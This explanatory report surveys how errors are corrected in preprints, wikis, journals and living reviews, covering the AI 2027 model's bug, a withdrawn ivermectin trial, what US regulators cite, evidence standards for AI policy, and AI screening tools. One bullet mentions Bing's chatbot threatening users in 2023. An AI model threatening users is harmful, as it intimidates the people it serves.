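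Mistakes are harder to correct when a paper has copies on other sites. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, describes one case in *Preprint server removes study attributing increased infant mortality to vaccines* (2026). One server withdrew the preprint, but a second copy stayed up on Zenodo, a general research archive. Zenodo added a warning only after Retraction Watch asked about it.

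### A forecasting model with a bug

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario, released in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. The scenario supports that date with a computer model that forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply.

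One version of the model extends a trend that METR measured in AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that it completes with a given success rate, in this case 80%. The authors gave a weight of about 40–45% to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. On 19 June the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then even infinitely many doublings take only:

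4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The model's curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, however weak the AI is at the start. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. titotal also found that the model's written description didn't always match its code, and that the model fitted past data badly.

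The AI 2027 team made such problems easy to find by publishing their code and offering money for criticism. One member, Eli Lifland, checked titotal's draft critique for factual errors and agreed to several changes before it came out. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised both the critique and the team's use of it to improve their model.

The full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, did not appear until December. It rejected most of the criticisms but reported the effect of those it accepted. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, plus a few smaller things, moved the median date in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One bug that titotal had found accounted for nine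 of the 27 months. Titotal and Johnson each received $500.

The two sides never agreed about the curve. The authors now think they should have given accelerating growth more weight, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. titotal sees no evidence for the particular curve they chose. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the code, but nobody can yet test how fast time horizons will grow over the next few years. Open code and a bounty therefore speed up bug fixes but help much less with disputed judgements.

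On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a new model. Newspapers then got the change wrong. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the authors explain that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared the old forecast's single most likely year with a figure from the new model based on median settings, which exaggerated the change. They admit that they hadn't displayed the comparable figures prominently. They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, changed what the new model's website shows by default, and listed their past forecasts with dates and, for many, reasons. Here are Lifland's for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work:

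| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results of the original model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Partly corrections to that model |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier than in January | AI coding had improved faster than expected |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the reason for the last row. The reasons beside the dates show that the July forecast moved partly because the authors had made mistakes, and the April 2026 forecast because the world had changed. Without these reasons, the list would make the group look indecisive.

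### A withdrawn trial inside other people's reviews

An error in a study also spreads to every review that includes it. In 2020 an Egyptian team led by Elgazzar posted a preprint about ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The preprint described one of the largest randomised trials of the drug at the time and reported that ivermectin cut deaths by more than 90%. In mid-July 2021 the preprint server Research Square withdrew it after receiving evidence of plagiarism and of anomalies in the data.

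Several systematic reviews concluded that ivermectin saves lives. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, a plan for a checklist to detect untrustworthy trials, reports that the reviewers had unknowingly included trials whose authors appear to have made up some or all of the data. One spreadsheet contained repeated blocks of patient data. Without the suspect trials, the evidence no longer showed a clear benefit.

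One group of reviewers retracted its review and planned a new version without the Egyptian trial. The journal had already published an expression of concern, a formal warning that a paper may be unreliable. Another group, led by Kory, published a letter saying that its results hardly changed without the trial. But *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that the letter also added data from three other studies and dropped another study without disclosing these changes. Readers couldn't tell how much of the remaining benefit came from them.

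Cruciani, Pati and colleagues (2021) explain in *Correction* that they didn't know Research Square had withdrawn the preprint when they submitted their own review in August 2021, about a month after the withdrawal. News organisations including The Guardian had already reported the problem, but neither the team nor the journal's referees caught it before publication. The correction appeared on 14 December, five months after the withdrawal. When the team left out the Egyptian trial, ivermectin no longer had a statistically significant effect on deaths among severely ill patients.

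Cruciani and colleagues still had little to take back, because they had rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Cautious wording limits the damage from undiscovered errors. A later analysis, *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, labels each trial by its risk of bias, with "potential fraud" as a separate label, so readers can see which results depend on doubtful trials. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*, which looks back at the episode, cites the argument by Lawrence and colleagues that reviews are at risk if they rely only on the summary figures that trials publish. A reviewer who asks for individual patients' records may spot repeated blocks of data, which don't show up in an average.

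### How long do corrections usually take?

All three cases are well known because somebody found the errors, so they are no guide to how many mistakes a typical preprint, website or review contains, or what share get corrected. They also drew far more attention than most work does, so their errors were probably corrected faster than usual.

For medical trials there are broader figures. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, examined 1,330 randomised trials that journals had retracted. The median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter of the trials had stood for about seven and a half years or longer. Even these figures are too low as an estimate for flawed trials in general, because they leave out every flawed trial that no journal has retracted yet. Much of the delay comes after somebody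 has reported a problem. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that journals take a median of 22.1 months from receiving a concern to making a first correction. (That is longer than the whole 21.3 months because it comes from a different set of papers.)

The retracted trials had found their way into 847 systematic reviews. Authors published 324 of these, or 38%, after at least one of the trials had been retracted, as Cruciani's team did. Xu and colleagues then repeated 3,902 of the reviews' analyses without the retracted trials:

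| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| The treatment's effect switched direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Most conclusions therefore stayed the same, but analyses with few studies were more likely to change. Reviews on AI risk often have only a few studies on each question, so a single bad study could distort their results more. Clinical guidelines had used 68 of the reviews with the most distorted results, affecting 157 documents.

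*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, published in July 2026, puts the share of systematic reviews corrected after a retraction at only 5%. Researchers also keep citing retracted papers. A study quoted in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) found that retraction reduced citations by about 60% compared with papers that had not been retracted. At that rate, a paper that would otherwise get ten citations a year would still get about four, although some of those may mention the retraction.

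Wikipedia's editors fix obvious damage much faster than plausible mistakes. In 2004 Fernanda Viégas and colleagues found that editors typically reversed the deletion of most of an article within about three minutes. When the philosopher P. D. Magnus put invented claims into articles about famous philosophers, editors removed between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. In 2005 experts recruited by *Nature* compared 42 science articles in Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*, and four serious errors in total in each. *Britannica* disputed the comparison. Wikipedia has changed a great deal in the roughly two decades since these studies. It also has a huge number of volunteers, whereas a false claim could stay up for years on a wiki with as few recent edits as AI Impacts'.

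### How the formats compare

The table shows how each format usually handles the four steps.

| Format | Who notices an error? | Who has to accept it? | How fast can the text change? | How do earlier readers find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference paper | Any careful reader, often by private complaint | The editors, even against the author's wishes | Often after years | From a formal notice, if they check |
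| Preprint | Any reader, but arXiv has no comments | Usually the author; the server in serious cases | Within days if the author agrees | From the version list, if they return |
| Forum post | Commenters, mainly on popular posts | The author | At once | From the comments, if they return |
| Wiki | Any visitor | Other editors | At once | From the page history, if they look |
| Living literature review | Readers who write to the author | The author | At once | By email, if the author announces it |
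| Living systematic review | The team, if it rechecks included studies | The team and its editors | With the next version, often after months | From notes on the new version |
| Living database | Users and maintainers | The maintainers | With the next version | From release notes |
| Official scientific report | Reviewers and outside experts | The writers and the chair | Usually with the next edition | From the new edition, if it lists the change |

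Journals are the slowest to change the text, but they can retract a paper without waiting for its author to admit a mistake. Journals alone started 85% of the retractions that Xu and colleagues studied, and authors alone started only 9%. If a forum author or the writer of a single-author review refuses to admit a mistake, critics can usually only publish their objections elsewhere. That worked for AI 2027 because its authors wanted criticism, but it might not work with an author who has a reputation or a funding bid to protect.

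Every format does worst at telling earlier readers. Most rely on people coming back to a text they have already read.

### When a silent edit fixes only the page

One weakness of documents that authors can revise is that a correction can erase the evidence of the error. Suppose a wiki page has 1,000 new readers a month, and an editor fixes a serious mistake after ten months. About 10,000 people have read the wrong version. If one in twenty comes back, 500 will see the corrected version, and many of them won't notice the change unless the page mentions it. The other 9,500 will go on believing what they read. When a journal retracts a paper, colleagues, databases and newspapers can at least pass the retraction notice on to people who read the original paper.

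Silent edits also cause problems for critics. The AI 2027 team put a revised timeline model online on 8 June 2025, eleven days before titotal's critique came out, and didn't announce it. Most of the critique was about the earlier model, so titotal had to link to an archived copy of the method to show readers what the objections referred to. Lifland later apologised for the quiet update. The new model dealt with some of the objections, so a reader who compared the critique with the live site might have concluded that titotal had misread it.

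Version numbers are the simplest remedy. If a civil servant cites version 3 of a page, anyone can check later whether that version had the error, provided the old versions stay online. A change log also shows what changed, which a version number does not, and it is most useful if each entry gives the old claim, the new claim, the date and the reason. For the imaginary weapons filter, an entry could read: "14 February: share of attempts blocked changed from 95% to about half, because of a new attack. The original test was correct. Do not rely on the old figure for current decisions." A wiki's automatic history has the same information in theory, but it displays a correction that reverses a conclusion in the same way as a fixed comma. Authors should therefore mark the few changes that affect a conclusion and list them at the top of the page.

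The AI Futures Project now does much of this. Its January 2026 post opens with a note directing readers to a newer forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group said it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It decided they would not, and said it had edited its supporting documents to match. Anyone who had used the earlier dates as plain predictions could then see that they needed to adjust them.

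Retirement notices, which medical teams almost never post, would also tell readers from what date the absence of corrections no longer means anything.

People who never return to a source won't see these records, so some corrections have to be sent to them. A living review with an email list can send important changes to its subscribers. Researchers can use services that alert them when a paper they have cited is retracted. They can also check their references against the Retraction Watch database. According to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025), the database had more than 59,000 entries by May 2025 and now belongs to Crossref, which registers most journals' DOIs. Xu and colleagues want review authors to make this check before they publish and to state in advance what they will do with a retracted trial. The check would have warned few people about the Toner-Rodgers paper before May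 2025, because MIT's doubts were still confidential. A retraction database also has no entries for forum posts or wiki pages that turned out to be wrong.

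## What do researchers and policymakers cite and trust?

The more people rely on a text, the more damage its errors can do. Citations are the easiest sign of reliance to count, although people also cite work they haven't read and use work they never cite. In the AI field, most of the evidence is about citations. Evidence about unacknowledged influence, and about what officials find credible, comes mainly from other fields.

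### What people send to US regulators

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined which sources people cite in such comments on AI. From 208 search results, they chose 40 dockets, the public files agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 were closely related to AI, and each had led to a government response such as guidance or a report.

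The team collected 13,698 comments. It removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, then files without readable text and near-identical comments from organised campaigns. That left 2,664 comments from companies, trade associations, civil society groups, universities, government bodies and individuals.

An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations, using separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers checked it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. Depending on the type of item, the model found 81–90% of what they had marked, and 80–82% of what it extracted was correct, so the totals are approximate.

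Of the 26,540 sources, 54% were websites, 20% research articles, 19% government documents and 6% legal sources. The team checked whether each research article had passed peer review by the day of the comment. Preprints accounted for 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles (41.9%). These citations went to 921 different preprints, and journals or conferences later published 401 of them (43.5%). Some of the others were recent and may still be published. A regulator who accepted only peer-reviewed papers would have excluded about two-fifths of the research citations, and fewer than half of the preprints would have become acceptable since.

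Some groups cited far more than others. The table compares comments of equal length, with companies set at 1.

| Commenter | Citations of all kinds | Citations to research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Companies | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |

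Companies cited little, but the trade associations that often represent them cited legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may describe their own experience and leave the legal case to the associations. The share of preprints among cited research articles ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant once the team adjusted for comment length and for organisations that commented several times.

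More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 of them, including companies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups, made 55% of all self-citations. When companies cited their own research papers, 64% of those papers were preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. The company figure rests on only 117 citations, and the team treats it as a lead for further study. (The paper's discussion says that businesses refer to their own research most often. Its figures show the opposite, since 40% of the papers that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for companies.)

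The count can't show how often commenters cite forum posts or wikis on AI risk. Of the 14,403 websites, 3,497 were news articles, 914 belonged to educational institutions and 276 were social media posts. The other 9,716 had no narrower category and probably include any LessWrong posts, company blogs and technical reports.

This evidence shows what people sent to regulators, which may differ from what regulators believed. Tran and colleagues could not trace any influence, because many of the consultations have not led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so an agency's mention of a comment is weak evidence that the comment had influence. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect a rule from legal challenge. Other governments may be no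 more receptive. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three countries that had asked the public about AI risks and found that officials did not appear responsive to the few people who replied.

### What governments cite in their own documents

Most government documents cite no research that a database can detect. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed 17.5 million documents on all subjects in Overton, an index of writing by and for policymakers. They counted how many had at least one reference to scholarly work:

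| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share with a scholarly reference |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Other, mainly online repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% |

Governments may use research in more than the 4.7% of documents that cite it. Officials may read a study without citing it. They may also get its findings from a report by a think tank or an international body, and cite that report instead of the study. More government documents cite another policy document (7.4%) than cite research directly.

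The method also misses some references. Overton looks for each cited work in Crossref, the register of DOIs, and Murat and colleagues then kept only works that also appeared in at least one of four academic databases. A forum post or wiki page without a DOI isn't counted, even if officials cite it. Some arXiv preprints may be missing too, because arXiv gets its DOIs from a different agency. Overton also has more trouble matching references in Japanese or Chinese, which lowers the figure for governments that publish in those languages.

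An earlier study, *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024), followed 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them by June 2020. The share was just over 8% for review articles, 4.4% for ordinary articles and 0.4% for conference papers. Policymakers seem to prefer work that sums up a subject. However, clinical guidelines had cited only ten of the 46 living reviews in the overview described earlier.

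The low figure for conference papers matters for AI because the field publishes much of its best work at conferences. The figure is partly due to the subject rather than the format, since policy documents had cited less than 1% of all publications in mathematics and computer science, compared with 12% in the social sciences and humanities. The data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so governments' interest in computer science has probably grown since then.

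Policy documents are also slow to cite new research. They had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019. This delay adds to the publication lag, so a finding about what AI systems can do may be several models out of date before a government report cites it.

Preprint citations in academic papers about AI policy have risen quickly. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, found that the share of US papers on the subject that cite at least one arXiv preprint rose from 2.8% in 2015 to 37.8% in 2024. They also say, with examples but no counts, that US government documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework cite preprints, while the European Union still relies heavily on peer-reviewed work in its legal texts.

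Tran and colleagues compare their 41.9% with a later paper by Suh and Byrne, which they describe as finding that preprint citation in AI policy documents reached 40% in 2024. The similarity may be a coincidence. Suh's earlier study, which covered academic papers rather than government documents, measured the share of papers that cited at least one preprint, so a paper with one preprint among 50 references counted as much as a paper that cited only preprints. Tran and colleagues counted each citation separately, so if the later paper used the same method as Suh's earlier study, the two percentages measure different things.

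### Why do researchers rarely cite forum posts and wikis?

Systematic reviews often leave out forum posts by design. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, on 1 November 2023. They also followed the references of 11 influential papers to catch important work that the databases lacked. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383. They did not search LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and they acknowledge that a comprehensive review would analyse both.

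A practical reason for this choice is that a systematic search has to be repeatable, but forum authors may edit or delete posts between searches. There is also no agreed test of which posts are good enough to include.

But leaving out forums can affect a review's conclusions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety research covers a wide range of practical problems, such as noisy data and attacks that fool a model, and they argue against treating the field as mainly about threats to human existence. Much of the writing on those threats is on the forums they left out, so their review may describe peer-reviewed research accurately, but it can't show what the whole field works on.

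Excluding a post from one review also makes it harder for later reviewers to find, because they often find papers by following references. A post that no paper cites will probably be left out of the next review too. Its author can avoid this by turning it into a preprint, as long as arXiv accepts that kind of paper.

A wiki page may also have changed by the time a reader follows the link. Universities discourage citing wikis, too. In its 2017 citation guidelines, MIT told students not to cite Wikipedia in academic papers, while admitting that many people use it for a quick explanation.

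### Influence without citation

If people use Wikipedia without citing it, citation counts will greatly understate its influence. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested this with a randomised experiment. They cite an estimate that only 0.01% of scientific articles cite a Wikipedia entry, so they looked for its influence in the words that scientists use.

PhD students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover, such as the synthesis of hydrastine. In January 2015 researchers published a random half of them on Wikipedia and held back the rest. They measured how closely the wording of new chemistry papers in Elsevier's journals resembled each article, both in the six months before the upload and in a six-month period that began three months after it.

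The held-back articles show what would have happened anyway. Chemists' interests change, so new papers gradually became less like those articles. Papers became slightly more like the published ones. In percentage points of similarity, the changes were:

held-back articles: −0.0255

published articles: +0.0075

effect of Wikipedia: 0.0075 − (−0.0255) = 0.033

This is small compared with the average similarity of about 1.5%, but that average includes a huge number of papers on unrelated chemistry. Among the papers closest in subject, Thompson and Hanley found an increase of about 7% in the number that closely resembled a published article. They roughly estimate that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 journal papers, a figure scaled up from 41 papers at Elsevier to all publishers.

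The researchers also found that papers listed as references in the new Wikipedia articles later received more academic citations. So a wiki page can affect which studies scientists cite even when nobody cites the page itself. In *Nature*'s report on the experiment (Zastrow, 2017), Neil Thompson said that Wikipedia articles could at their best serve as constantly updated review articles that anyone can read.

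Thompson and Hanley's paper shows the risk to policymakers of citing an early version, because the revision reversed a finding about who benefits most from Wikipedia. The abstract of the 2017 draft says that Wikipedia influences about one in every 300 words in related journal articles, and that people without access to journals benefit most. The revised abstract drops the estimate, and the revised text says that the influence is strongest among researchers in the richest quarter of countries.

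Judges use Wikipedia too, although their profession expects them to rely on legal sources. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Ireland, where only nine Supreme Court decisions had Wikipedia articles at the start of 2019. Law students, with some help from academics, wrote 154 more, and the researchers published 77 of them, chosen at random. The students had access to a university law library, but readers could not tell that the writers had any legal training.

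The peer-reviewed version, *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024), reports that judges became meaningfully more likely to cite a case as a precedent if it had a Wikipedia article. The wording of the articles also influenced the wording of judgments. Both effects appeared in the High Court but not in the two courts above it. High Court judges have more cases, and the researchers suspect that time pressure makes people rely on whatever is easiest to find. A ministry official with a day to write a briefing on AI is under similar pressure.

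Neither experiment tested a page about AI risk, and a small wiki is unlikely to have the same influence. The chemistry articles, or the larger pages that Wikipedia's editors merged them into, averaged over 4,400 views a month. Thompson and Hanley also tried the experiment with 45 articles on econometrics, the statistics of economic data, but these had less than a thirtieth as many views, too few to detect an effect reliably. AI Impacts' wiki may be closer to the econometrics pages in views. But Wikipedia's own articles on AI probably influence officials and researchers who would never cite them.

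### What do officials find credible?

Officials seem to care about more than whether a source has passed peer review. Tran and colleagues cite a survey by Topazian and colleagues of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An AI company or an independent researcher could therefore make a strong impression with unpublished test results and a specific proposal, even without references. The low number of citations in company comments may not be much of a disadvantage.

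The institution behind a source also matters. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on interviews with people in policy and international development who used AVA, an AI tool that draws its answers from World Bank reports. One used ChatGPT to plan projects and AVA to get "real information". Users treated AVA's answers as serious policy recommendations because they came from World Bank reports and had citations that were easy to check. The interviews were about development, so they don't show which institutions officials trust on AI. But they are consistent with the approach of the International AI Safety Report, which accepts sources without peer review and relies on the standing of its writers and reviewers.

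A respected journal doesn't guarantee that politicians on both sides will use a study. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 *Science* paper by Furnas and colleagues, which found that US congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cite largely different research. Of the papers that either side cited, only 5% were cited by both. The two sides may work on different subjects, but the figure is so low that they probably also choose different studies on the same subjects. If AI risk becomes a party issue, a review by a single author could be cited by only one side, however careful the author is.

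Interests also affect which sources people choose. Another study that Tran and colleagues cite found that, in comments on tobacco rules, opponents relied more than supporters on work that had not been peer reviewed or whose authors had conflicts of interest. Regulators therefore have reason to ask who paid for a preprint and whether others have checked it, but not to ignore all preprints, since every kind of organisation cites them in the comments on AI.

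### How much evidence should a law need?

The dispute about when governments should regulate AI is now partly about which sources to trust. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published an article calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal" measures, the risks used to justify them should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

The article recommends that researchers and policymakers list the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each (how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology), list the possible policies, and work out in advance which policies would suit which circumstances. The case for this approach is that a strict law is costly and hard to undo. If the feared harm turns out to be unlikely, the law will have held back useful products for nothing and may have drawn attention away from a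 more serious problem.

Politicians have made similar arguments. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, saying that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence can stop it from ever being collected. They argue that the available evidence is biased, for several reasons:

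- Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Some harms are easier to measure than others. A test can catch a model that makes openly racist statements much more easily than one with subtle biases in its associations.
- A good record says little about a disaster that hasn't happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986.
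- Companies that new laws would affect pay for much of the research and carry out some of it themselves.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is misusing it. They themselves warn against treating the other side as a single group. They criticise Bommasani's article because five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The website later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't answer the article's argument.

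Their solution is to separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to register a model or report incidents is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these cost little and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports on how companies keep their models secure.

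A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of rule need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, which will otherwise happen with probability p. The rule is worth having if p × H is greater than C, so the probability has to be above:

p = C / H

If the harm would cost $10 billion, a reporting rule that costs $10 million is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. A ban that costs $2 billion needs a probability above 20%. These figures are invented, and no real rule would prevent all of the harm. But a forum post with a sound argument might persuade a minister that a danger is more than 0.1% likely, while hardly anyone would accept it as proof that the danger is 20% likely.

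The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard of evidence only to highly committal policies, and they also call for incident reporting and monitoring. But according to Casper and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues don't say what regulators should do to bring these about. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should make companies produce evidence now or wait for researchers to gather it.

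Some critics say that process rules would burden developers and lead step by step to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require, and that if the new information persuades a government to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended. Their reply is more convincing for large companies than for small ones, which may not have staff to write the reports.

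Another key disagreement is whether anyone can estimate p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because we have no past data to check them against. If they are right, the calculation above can't settle anything about loss of control. But a government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to act, and doing nothing also carries a risk.

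Bommasani's critics also say that his group's goals are too vague. They argue that the AI Risk Repository had already met the first goal, listing the ways AI could cause harm, before the article came out. The repository did already provide that list, but it doesn't help with the harder goal of working out how much danger AI adds.

### "Gold Standard Science"

In a 2021 memorandum, President Biden told US agencies to base decisions on the best available science and data. President Trump withdrew the memorandum in January 2025 and signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science" that May. Tran and colleagues summarise the order as directing agencies to base their decisions on reproducible and transparent science.

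Those two requirements don't necessarily favour journals. A preprint with public code and data meets them better than a peer-reviewed paper whose data nobody else can see. Even a forum post can be transparent if readers can repeat its calculations, as they could with Toby Ord's figures on reinforcement learning. A company's report on its own unreleased model meets them poorly, although it may be the only evidence there is. Reproducibility is also generally hard to achieve in AI research, because nobody can repeat a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

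However, the order's definition of gold-standard science also includes unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. An agency could cite these criteria to dismiss a preprint or company report, or cite the document's open data to justify using it.

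## What does upkeep cost, and can AI do it?

Keeping a review up to date can take anywhere from a few minutes to most of a working week each month, depending mainly on how much new research appears. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six medical teams trying out the format. The researchers interviewed 27 people and surveyed the teams every month from October 2017 to July 2018. The number of records a team screened in a month ranged from three to 300, and the time it spent on its review ranged from five minutes to 32 hours. One team found no new studies during the trial and described the work as very light, while another found 96.

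On the Cochrane reviews, the information specialists who ran the searches also spent between half an hour and six hours a month, and managing editors spent up to three and a half hours. One specialist said that the search for an ordinary update takes one to five days every two years, whereas a living review needs a morning every month. Over two years, that is 24 mornings, or 12 working days, more than twice the five-day maximum for an ordinary update.

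The hours also don't measure the whole burden. One author called the review "a job that never ends", and an information specialist asked what would happen if a key team member took leave. When a managing editor suggested the format to another group of authors, they were put off by having to keep a review constantly in mind.

### What have grants paid for?

The busiest month in the medical trial took a fifth of one person's time, assuming a full-time month is 160 hours. Clancy says grants for living literature reviews usually pay for more, a quarter to a third of an author's time, but those authors also write new articles.

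Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced $301,070 for living literature reviews and named six that it had supported, which would be about $50,000 each if they shared the money equally. It separately announced a $35,000 grant for Florian Jehn's review of research on societal collapse. It also announced another $1,136,459 for living reviews, so the programme has cost at least $1.4 million.

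The same funder gave $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a website that curates information on AI risk scenarios for policymakers and researchers. The grant went to the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that studies global catastrophic risks. One year of this funding is about three times Jehn's whole grant, and about the cost of a single medical review. An ordinary systematic review takes more than 16 months and costs over $100,000, according to *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), a page by the team behind otto-SR, an AI system for writing reviews.

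### Why do new papers win?

Funders often pay for a finished review and leave its upkeep to the authors. In 2026 the Global Research Initiative on Open Science offered up to €80,000 for each of several evidence syntheses (BIOPRO, 2026) and expected the projects to run for 12 months. A team that finishes on time has a new publication, but it needs another grant or free time to check the review a year later.

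Journals can make updating even less attractive. Authors complained to Millard and colleagues that Cochrane's separate DOI for each version hurt their citation counts. One team that published several versions in a short time said the versions differed little and that it felt like "a lot of work for a diminishing return". Citations help researchers get jobs and promotions, so an author with a free month has good reason to start a new paper rather than update an old one. Wiki editors get even less credit, because readers rarely know who wrote which part of a page.

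Some of the medical authors saw a career benefit, because living reviews were new and brought publicity and extra publications. That benefit will probably shrink as the format becomes ordinary. Five of the six teams had money for staff, but authors still doubted they could keep up the pace without more. These are the views of a few teams, and nobody in the trial measured how universities weigh an update against a new paper. A grant that pays for an author's time avoids part of the problem, because the author can work on old articles without losing income.

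### How well does AI do each task?

Ordinary software already does much of the searching. The team reviewing Zika virus research had automated its daily searches of three databases and the removal of duplicates. But the best tools in the trial recognised randomised trials, so they gave less help to teams that also needed other kinds of study. A review of AI risk would have the same difficulty, because it would draw on company reports, forum posts and accounts of incidents.

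Screening is where AI has the strongest results. The team behind otto-SR tested it on 32,357 records from five published reviews, against researchers with graduate-level training. In the latest version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR has a sensitivity of 96.7%, meaning that it kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews. The human figure was 81.7%. Specificity, the share of irrelevant records correctly thrown out, was about the same, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for people. For a search that returns 10,000 records, 100 of them eligible, these rates would give:

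| | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept | 97 | 82 |
| Eligible studies missed | 3 | 18 |
| Irrelevant records kept | 208 | 188 |

The original reviewers' decisions served as the right answers, so if they had wrongly excluded a study, anyone who kept it lost a point.

Other tools save work without replacing people. Natarajan and colleagues report that GPT-4o, with refined instructions, found every study the human reviewers eventually included and could have cut their screening by 65–85%. People using the LitQuest platform had to read only 36% of the records on average. But results vary between reviews. When GPT-5 ranked abstracts by how likely Cochrane reviewers were to have included them, some of the included studies ranked so low that a person would still have had to read everything.

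The next task, copying the results out of each study, is the most laborious step in a living review, according to *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*. On 4,495 data points, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and people 79.7%. Otto-SR still made about 310 errors, compared with about 910 for people.

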